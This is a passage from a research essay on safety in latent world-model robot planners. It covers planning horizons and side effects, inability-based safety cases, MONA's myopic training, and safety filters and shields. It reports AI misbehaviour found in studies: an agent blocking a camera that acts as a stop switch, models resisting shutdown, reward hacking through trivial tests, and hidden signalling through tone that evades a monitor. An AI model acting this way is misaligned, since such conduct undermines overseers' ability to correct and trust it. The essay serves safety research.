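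| 2 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 8 | Breaks through |
| 3 | 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 13 | Breaks through |
| 4–7 | 4 | 2 | 9–20 | Breaks through |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Breaks through |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Walks round |
| 10 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 | Walks round |

The agent becomes destructive when its horizon increases from 1 to 2, and careful again when it increases from 8 to 9. With a longer horizon, the planner can follow more routes to their end, and it then chooses among them by cost. It breaks the wall at middle horizons because that route is shorter, whereas in the timer example the only route to the goal was long and began with interference. A limited horizon therefore favors short routes, which can be mild or drastic.

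Discounting can produce the same pattern. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), going left gives an immediate reward of 10, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The value of going right is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only for $\gamma$ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it heavily discounts the 50, and a far-sighted agent goes left because the later −50 largely cancels the gain.

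The result for the wall depends on how heavily the damage counts. The next table gives the horizons at which the agent shows each behavior.

| Cost of a broken wall | Stays put | Breaks through | Walks round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (damage invisible) | 1 | 2 or more | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2–9 | 10 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 2–8 | 9 or more |
| 3.5 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9 or more |
| 5 | 1–8 | Never | 9 or more |

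If the cost cannot reflect the damage, for example because that part of the wall is out of the camera's view, a longer horizon never stops the agent from breaking the wall. At a horizon of 10 or more, walking round and breaking through both cost 0, and the agent breaks through because that takes fewer moves. With a penalty of 5, the agent leaves the wall intact at every horizon, and the horizon affects only whether it reaches its goal.

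A longer horizon also helps only when a careful route exists. If someone bricks up the gap, an agent with a penalty of 2 breaks through at every horizon of 2 or more.

The tables assume a perfect search, which makes long horizons look safer than they would be in practice. At a horizon of 9, only one sequence goes round the wall and ends at a cost of 1. Hundreds break through the wall and end on the goal at a cost of 2, including 84 that use only upward moves and pauses. More than nine times out of ten, a random sample of 9,000 sequences would include at least one that breaks through, but it would hardly ever include the one that goes round. A planner with a long enough horizon may therefore still break the wall because its search missed the better plan.

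Foresight can also come from the cost function, so the training recordings can matter more than the horizon. Suppose the cost is a learned estimate of the number of steps left, like Singh's in TwoRoom. If the recordings show agents breaking walls, the estimate at the start is 3 and a push lowers it to 2, so even an agent with a horizon of 1 breaks the wall. If the recordings show only agents walking round, the estimate at the start is 10 and a step toward the gap lowers it to 9, so the same agent goes round the wall. It might still break the wall if the network, which has never seen a broken wall, happens to give one a low estimate.

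### What a hierarchical planner adds

In the grid, a hierarchical planner could find the careful route with a short horizon at both levels. Suppose each coarse step covers up to five ordinary steps and the coarse level plans two coarse steps ahead. Its horizon then covers the whole detour, which it chooses because the detour has a cost of 0 and breaking through has a cost of 2. Its first subgoal is the gap at (4,1). A fine level that plans two steps ahead and keeps this subgoal until it arrives would walk along the wall rather than push, because walking lowers its cost much faster.

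Recorded behaviour may add some protection. If nobody in the recordings broke a wall, the coarse level probably has no macro-action for doing so. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes a planner that also clips its macro-actions to the usual range. But the fine level can still try any movement. If the coarse level mistakenly sets a subgoal directly behind the wall, the fine level faces the original choice and breaks through. This could well happen, since a coarse model predicts where the robot will be after several steps but not how it gets there.

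A coarse planner can also combine recorded behaviors into a plan that no recording shows. Suppose the recordings include a technician guiding the arm to turn off a timer and, separately, many long trips across the room. The planner could combine the two if that let it reach a distant goal. The planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* similarly combined random movements in the mazes. Hierarchy therefore makes it easier to find means whose benefits come late, while the recordings limit which means are available. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

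### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to vary the horizon of a latent planner and measure side effects or interference with a stop switch. The closest one, in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses a much simpler agent in a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent's task is to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so it works much like a stop switch.

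The agent's reward is flawed because it gives 1 point for every box and deducts only 0.01 per step. The agent can therefore gain by placing one box in front of the camera, pushing the other into the hole and then pushing in the first. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's best behaviour for horizons from 1 to 50 steps.

With a very short horizon, the agent often failed to complete the task. Longer horizons made it more successful, but also more likely to block the camera. When the boxes were partly transparent, so that the agent needed two or three of them to block the view, it began to interfere only at longer horizons. In another version, the agent also received an estimate of how useful each action was for the intended task. With a good estimate, a horizon of 1 was enough to complete the task without blocking the camera. A better cost function has a similar effect on a latent planner.

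The experiment shows that interference can grow with the horizon, but not that long horizons favour drastic means in general. The drastic plan, blocking the camera, earns more than pushing in one box but also takes longer, and Farquhar and colleagues did not include a case where the drastic plan was shorter. The result also depends on the flawed reward, since a planner whose goal image shows one box in the hole would gain nothing from pushing in a second.

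Other studies measure damage or resistance to shutdown but do not test how either changes with the planning horizon. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of grid-world tasks for measuring side effects, uses $\gamma = 0.97$ because training worked well with it. Thorstad's 2026 paper discusses tests of 13 language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

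### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would vary the length of the drastic and the careful route separately. Four simulated scenes would be enough to begin with.

| Scene | Drastic route | Careful route | Prediction if the horizon selects for nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable wall | 3 steps | 10 steps | Damage at middle horizons |
| Wall that needs a hammer from across the room | 10 steps | 3 steps | No damage |
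| Two routes of equal length | 10 steps | 10 steps | No increase in damage with the horizon |
| Timer that stops the robot early | 11 steps | None | Interference only at long horizons |

If planners with long horizons also do more damage in the hammer scene and the scene with equal routes, something other than nearness leads them to drastic means. The timer scene alone could not distinguish nearness from another cause, because both explanations predict interference at long horizons.

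Tests should keep the encoder, predictor and cost function the same while varying the horizon from 1 to about 30 steps. Researchers should repeat the tests with an exact simulator and, in small scenes, with a search that tries every action sequence. Otherwise a planner might look careful only because it predicted badly or searched too little. The world model's training data must also include walls breaking and timers stopping the robot, or a lack of interference would show only that the model had not learned what was possible.

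Each scene should have two versions, one where the goal image reveals the damage and one where it does not. A hierarchical planner should run in the same scenes with the same total reach, once with drastic actions in its recordings and once without.

The researchers would count every broken wall and disabled timer, including in failed attempts. They could measure other changes with the earth mover's distance, as *SafeLife 1.0* does. This is the least amount of moving needed to turn one arrangement of objects into another, and here it would compare the final scene with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. With about 140 attempts per setting, an increase from 5% to 15% in the share of attempts that cause damage would be statistically significant about 80% of the time.

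## Short-sightedness as a safeguard, by accident and by design

Until someone runs such an experiment, an operator who lets a short-sighted robot work near people has to rely on the argument that it cannot plan far enough ahead to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this kind of claim an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and AI developers have begun to use them too.

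Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments with the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant, the argument is one of inability. If the robber is an adult in jail, it is a control argument, because it depends on restrictions that someone imposes. A planner that stalls by accident is like the infant, and one whose operator deliberately caps its horizon is like the prisoner.

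### Three conditions for an inability argument

An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction on the system. Testers list the ways the system could cause unacceptable harm and design harmless "proxy tasks" that require the same abilities. The argument then depends on three conditions.

1. The incapacity covers the dangerous acts, so a system that fails the proxy tasks could not do the harm either.
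2. The system still fails after serious attempts to draw the ability out, usually by training it on demonstrations.
3. The system keeps failing after release, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

A stalling planner does not meet the first condition, because many harmful acts need no foresight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written for cyberattacks, focuses on the easiest harmful actions, since a system that cannot perform those very probably cannot perform harder ones. The easiest harmful action for a robot arm is a push, which a planner with a horizon of 1 can carry out. Hu's short-sighted planners tipped cups and walked off cliffs. At most, the argument covers acts whose benefits come late, such as disabling a stop switch.

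Moving a cup when given only a picture of the final state is a reasonable proxy task for those acts, because it also requires a detour. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner failed all 100 of its attempts with a cup or a box. But this failure does not meet the second condition, because one extra picture, of the gripper at the object, raised success to 80% with the same world model. A tester could likewise give the planner a picture of the gripper touching a stop switch. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in every reaching trial, so the arm can probably reach the switch already and needs only a subgoal that leads there.

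Clymer and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the system fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is hard to measure here because it depends heavily on training and search settings, as DINO-WM's two very different scores on PushT showed. According to the AI Security Institute, confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. The operator of a latent planner may not know how close that threshold is.

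The third condition is hard to meet for any model that outsiders can download. Meta released V-JEPA 2's code and trained weights, so anyone can change the planner's objective, horizon or search method. *V-JEPA 2-AC ViT-g (action-conditioned world model)*, an outside repackaging, puts the model in a single file that one program can run. It includes functions that predict the results of many candidate action sequences and compute how far each result is from the goal.

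### An outside attempt to add a coarse level

The code that accompanies *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* covers only the maze version of HWM. An outside developer has since reimplemented HWM's coarse level for V-JEPA 2-AC and published the weights as *vjepa2-hwm*.

The developer trained the coarse model on 21,247 successful recordings from the public DROID collection. The model has the same design as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, and was trained for 6,000 steps starting from that predictor's published weights. It predicted the future better than a chain of fine predictions at all 16 time gaps tested, from a quarter of a second to four seconds.

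Planning improved much less. The developer compared the direction of the first planned movement with the recorded one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For goals three seconds ahead, the flat planner scored 0.079 and the hierarchical planner 0.116. In a simulated reaching task, both planners failed all 20 attempts. The hierarchical planner started 12.9 cm from the target on average and came no closer than 9.9 cm.

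Using latents of real later frames as subgoals worked about equally well (0.124), so bad subgoals were not the cause. The fine level's cost was almost flat at the start of each attempt, and CEM returned hardly any movement. So in this case the stall persisted after release and after a competent attempt to remove it.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that the safeguard will last. HWM's developers got the method to work on a real arm, and the attempt may have failed because the simulated scene looked too different from the real video used to train the models. The next developer can also start from the published weights.

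### Cheap to remove, with every reason to do so

Most remedies require little extra computation. The memory of visited places needs no training and adds less than 1% to planning time, and the graph distance adds at most 7% to a search. Hierarchy can reduce computation. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the two-level planner matched or beat the flat one with as little as a third of the planning computation on PushT and a quarter in the mazes.

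Operators also want the stall gone, since a robot that stops halfway has not done its job. Assran and colleagues list long-horizon planning among V-JEPA 2-AC's limitations and expect progress on it to make many more tasks possible. Fung and colleagues want agents that plan and carry out the steps of a task on their own. None of these groups loses anything when the stall is removed, unless it was preventing an accident.

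| Date | Work | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | V-JEPA 2-AC, by Assran and colleagues | A real arm moved a cup, with two intermediate pictures from a person |
| April 2026 | HWM, in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | A real arm moved a cup with only the final picture |
| June 2026 | FF-JEPA, by Masip and colleagues | A simulated planner needed no goal picture, only demonstrations of the task |
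| October 2026 | *H-JEPA* | Several levels learned together, and planned better with less computation |
| November 2026 | WARP-JEPA, by Li and colleagues | The same kind of hierarchy ran 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks |
| November 2026 | EKR, by Zhao and colleagues | A memory helped existing planners avoid or leave traps, without training |

The first two rows are only ten months apart. An operator who had based a safety case on V-JEPA 2-AC's failure to move a cup by itself would have had to withdraw it within a year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts the same course for AI systems in general, with early safety cases relying on inability and being replaced by other arguments once systems cross dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues likewise rate inability arguments as strong evidence for weak systems but expect them to scale poorly to more capable ones.

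### What can be said for the stall

The idea that stalling protects people has some merit, but it is a conjecture. The papers that describe stalls treat them as a fault to correct.

Flat planners still fail to reach many distant goals. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026) tested LeWorldModel with CEM on three simulated driving tasks: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real parking lot. The planner reached 97% to 100% of goals 1.0 to 1.2 metres away, 30% to 33% at 2.4 metres, and 0% to 21% at 4 metres. The routes also differed between distances, so distance may not be the only cause of the decline. In the full parking tests, with goals 6.8 to 11.8 metres away, the planner never parked the car or the trailer and succeeded in 1% of the photorealistic cases.

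A stall also gives people time to intervene. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan an action, so a robot that repeats itself 20 times takes more than five minutes. Anyone in the room would probably notice and could switch it off. This only helps if someone is in the room, and faster planners shorten the delay.

It also assumes that the robot fails harmlessly. The parking study included a policy that an outside company had pretrained and Kim and colleagues had trained further on parking. On new car tasks, it succeeded in 15.6% of runs, and 77.1% of runs were unsafe, meaning that the car hit something or left the permitted area. With the trailer, it succeeded in only 3.1% of runs, but in another 70.8% it failed to park without committing either violation. This policy was not a latent planner, but its results show that we can infer little about harm from a low success rate.

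An operator who values the delay can build one in, for instance by making the robot stop and call someone when it makes no progress. That would be a control measure in Clymer and colleagues' sense. Control arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure, because anyone with a copy can remove the restriction. V-JEPA 2's weights are public, so a deliberate limit can protect people around one operator's robots but does not bind anyone else who runs the model.

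### Myopia as a training aim

AI safety researchers proposed deliberate short-sightedness well before latent planners existed. A myopic training objective rewards an agent only for the immediate merit of each action, so training gives it no incentive to set up later rewards.

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take the action an overseer approves of most instead of the one with the best outcome. In 2020, Richard Ngo argued against myopic training on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One risk, as Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, is that a model may learn to optimise for something internally, regardless of what its training rewarded.

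The disagreement is over how much an objective determines about the agent it produces. A language model learns to predict one word at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs. An agent could similarly learn long-range behaviour from short-range rewards. This objection is weaker against a latent planner, because its horizon is a number in the search program, which never scores anything beyond that horizon. But foresight can still enter through a learned cost function or proposals copied from recordings.

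### MONA: short-sighted optimisation, far-sighted approval

A purely myopic agent would be of little use for long tasks. MONA, the method behind the camera experiment, gets around this by taking the foresight from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

so an action can earn credit for everything that follows from it. MONA replaces the sum with a judgement:

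$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the model wrote better code, although its measured reward was lower.

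The other task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to pass the information on through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its score stayed the same when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

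These tasks have only two steps, and the team designed them to provoke cheating. In the programming task, to leave room for improvement, they told the model that it was a bad programmer. So the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would be needed.

The most relevant result for planners is that the hidden signalling came back in one version of the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems good to the overseer, because approval based on results rewards whatever produces them.

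V-JEPA 2-AC has a similar division of labour when a person supplies the subgoal images. A hierarchical planner instead chooses subgoals because its coarse model predicts that they lead to the goal, which is closer to basing approval on results. Automatic subgoals could therefore bring back the indirect strategies that a short horizon rules out. This is only an analogy, because these planners are not trained on rewards.

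MONA improves on a stall because it allows useful detours. A stalled planner misses both the trip to fetch the cup and the trip to the stop switch, while an overseer can approve the first but not the second. However, the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players in 2016 but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it gives up performance to avoid risks that are still limited.

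Its main weakness is that it does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have hard-coded the expected answers. For a robot, the equivalent is hitting the glass between the gripper and its target. The agent also still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

### Caps on horizon and movement

Anyone can check a cap on the horizon, which is an advantage over relying on a stall. Doubling the number of samples or changing the cost function may end a stall, but neither changes a horizon of 1.

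A short horizon greatly limits what a planner can do. With a horizon of 1, V-JEPA 2-AC needed a person's help to move a cup. The protection is also only partial. The agent in the grid broke the wall at middle horizons, and Zholus and colleagues' larger models found detours within the same limit. An operator who caps the horizon should therefore also keep the predictor, cost function and source of subgoals unchanged, and repeat the safety tests if any of them changes.

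A cap on the size of each movement, such as V-JEPA 2-AC's limit of about 13 cm, works differently because it limits what can happen before the robot looks again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than the smallest one that could have an unacceptable effect. That size depends on the surroundings. A 13 cm movement is harmless over an empty table, but even 2 cm may be too much next to a glass.

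Small steps also add planning time. A target 60 cm away needs at least five movements of 13 cm, which take V-JEPA 2-AC 80 seconds to plan. Small steps alone do not prevent accidents either. The vehicles in the parking tests drove at no more than 1.5 metres per second and planned in steps of 0.2 seconds, so each planned action covered at most 30 cm. One of the planners still had unsafe runs in 41.7% of its trailer tests.

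### Asking a person to approve subgoals

A hierarchical planner's subgoals are a natural point for human control because they are intermediate scenes that a program may be able to draw. The HWM team trained a decoder that turns the coarse level's latents back into images. They used it only to illustrate their results, but an operator could show each image to a person and let the fine level start only after the person agrees. If the image showed the gripper at the stop switch, the person could refuse. A stall does not depend on whether the subgoal is acceptable, and it does not show what the robot would do if it got free.

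The main drawback of having a person approve subgoals is the time it takes. HWM replans at every step, so an attempt with 18 actions, the length of V-JEPA 2-AC's cup task, could require 18 approvals. The program could keep an approved subgoal until the arm reaches it, which would require only a few approvals but make the robot slower to react to changes.

Having people supply the subgoals need not lower the planner's success rate. The planner did better with a hand-made picture of the grasp as its subgoal than with HWM's automatic subgoals. Supplying subgoals is also safer than approving them, for the same reason that MONA is strictest when overseers approve only the steps they would take themselves. But judging a plan is easier than making one, so approval would probably scale better.

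No one appears to have tested subgoal approval on a latent planner, but three weaknesses are easy to foresee. First, an image of a subgoal shows where the robot should end up but not what it will touch on the way. Second, the images can be blurred. In HWM, compressing macro-actions into fewer numbers made the images lose detail, although contact and the direction of movement often remained visible. Third, a decoder cannot reliably draw what the encoder has discarded, and H-JEPA's higher levels might discard details such as a person walking through the room.

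### Guardrail costs

The planners described so far have no term for damage, and the obvious remedy is to add one. LeCun's 2022 architecture has a place for it. Its cost module includes a hard-wired part that training cannot change, and LeCun has since described built-in safety terms of this kind as guardrails. In the notation used here, such a cost could be

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} h(\hat{z}_t)$$

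where $h$ estimates the harm in each predicted scene and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Unlike the plain goal distance, this also counts what happens along the route. The planner can keep a long horizon and still avoid damage, including damage on the direct path, where a stall offers no protection.

The penalty works only as well as the estimate of harm. In the breakable-wall example, a penalty of 5 kept the wall intact at every horizon. If the estimate were 30% too low, the penalty would be 3.5, and the agent would break through at horizons of 3 to 8. The search makes this worse, because it tends to find the plans whose harm the model underestimates.

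The closest test of a guardrail cost seems to be by Kim and colleagues, who trained a small network to read the distance to the nearest obstacle from LeWorldModel's predicted latents and gave any plan with a predicted collision a large penalty. Still, 36.5% of the car runs, 41.7% of the trailer runs and 12.5% of the photorealistic runs were unsafe. Both the predicted latents and the distances read from them contained errors, and a finite penalty discourages a dangerous plan without ruling it out. A test of LeCun's full architecture might turn out differently, but it would be subject to the same two sources of error.

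### Filters that overrule the planner

A safety filter checks each action that the planner proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, regardless of how much they would advance the goal. Since 2025, several groups have built filters that work on latents, so they can guard against accidents that are hard to describe in coordinates, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* first learns a margin $\ell(z)$ from labelled examples, which is negative for scenes in which the failure has happened. It then uses the world model to compute how well things can still turn out:

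$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\bigl(f(z,a)\bigr)\right\}$$

Here $f$ is the world model, and the formula leaves out a discount factor used in training. Suppose a bag is tilted but nothing has fallen out, so $\ell = 1$, and every action leads to a spill with a value of −1. Then $V = -1$, because the spill is already unavoidable. The filter has to step in before the robot reaches such a scene, and it hands control to a separate policy that has learned to keep $V$ as high as possible. The planner can therefore use a short horizon to pursue its goal, because the filter accounts for harm further ahead.

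Later versions change how the filter intervenes and who defines the harm. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) looks for the smallest correction to the proposed action that keeps the robot safe, instead of switching abruptly to the backup policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by giving the filter an image while the robot is in use.

Like the damage classifiers described earlier, these filters can use only the information the encoder has kept, and a camera image may not show how hot a pan is. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in cooking tasks on a real robot arm, using models with and without touch or heat sensors. Their remedies made the arm safer but also more cautious. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues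 (2026) describe the general problem that two situations can look equally good for the task but differ in something that determines which actions are safe.

A filter also inherits the world model's mistakes. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter during operation, using estimates of the model's prediction error. This makes the filter more robust, but the method reacts to errors instead of ruling them out and has no formal guarantee. When a single action can cause an accident, the adjustment may come too late.

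A filter also rejects some safe actions, an effect that Mootz and colleagues measured with their overlap measure. A strict filter can therefore stall a robot that would otherwise have finished its task.

### A shield that checks positions

The main method in Kim and colleagues' parking study plans with a latent world model but checks safety in ordinary space.

1. One network converts the predicted latents into positions and angles of the vehicle, and another marks the forbidden areas in the current camera image.
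2. The program adds a margin for error around every predicted position. To set the margin, the team measured the largest prediction error in each of 1,000 recorded drives, scaled so that near and distant predictions are comparable, and took the 951st smallest.
3. For each candidate plan, the shield keeps the longest opening part after which the vehicle could still brake to a stop without touching a forbidden area, even with the margin included.
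4. The planner chooses among these shortened plans, and the shield checks the final choice once more.

The table shows how often the vehicle parked successfully, with 96 runs per entry.

| Planner | Car | Tractor with trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for predicted collisions | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Predicted positions, no shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield without error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
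| Shield with error margin | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

None of the 288 runs with the full shield were unsafe. Pooled across the three tasks, this result is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer runs were unsafe.

The shield did not reduce success here, because many runs that would have ended in a violation ended in a parking space instead. But some just stopped, and the share of trailer runs that failed without any violation rose from 5.2% without the shield to 17.7% with it. The shield therefore causes stalls of its own. These come from a check on whether the next movement is safe, whereas accidental stalls occur when the planner cannot find its way.

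The formal guarantee is narrower than the results. Under it, a single plan carried out without replanning stays safe with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the situation resembles the recorded drives and the map of forbidden areas is conservative. The guarantee does not extend to a sequence as long as one of the trailer runs, which lasted 25.4 seconds, or 127 planned actions. The shield also needs position data for training and a goal given as a position instead of a picture. It assumes that obstacles stand still while the vehicle carries out its plan, so it would need further work to protect a person walking through the scene.
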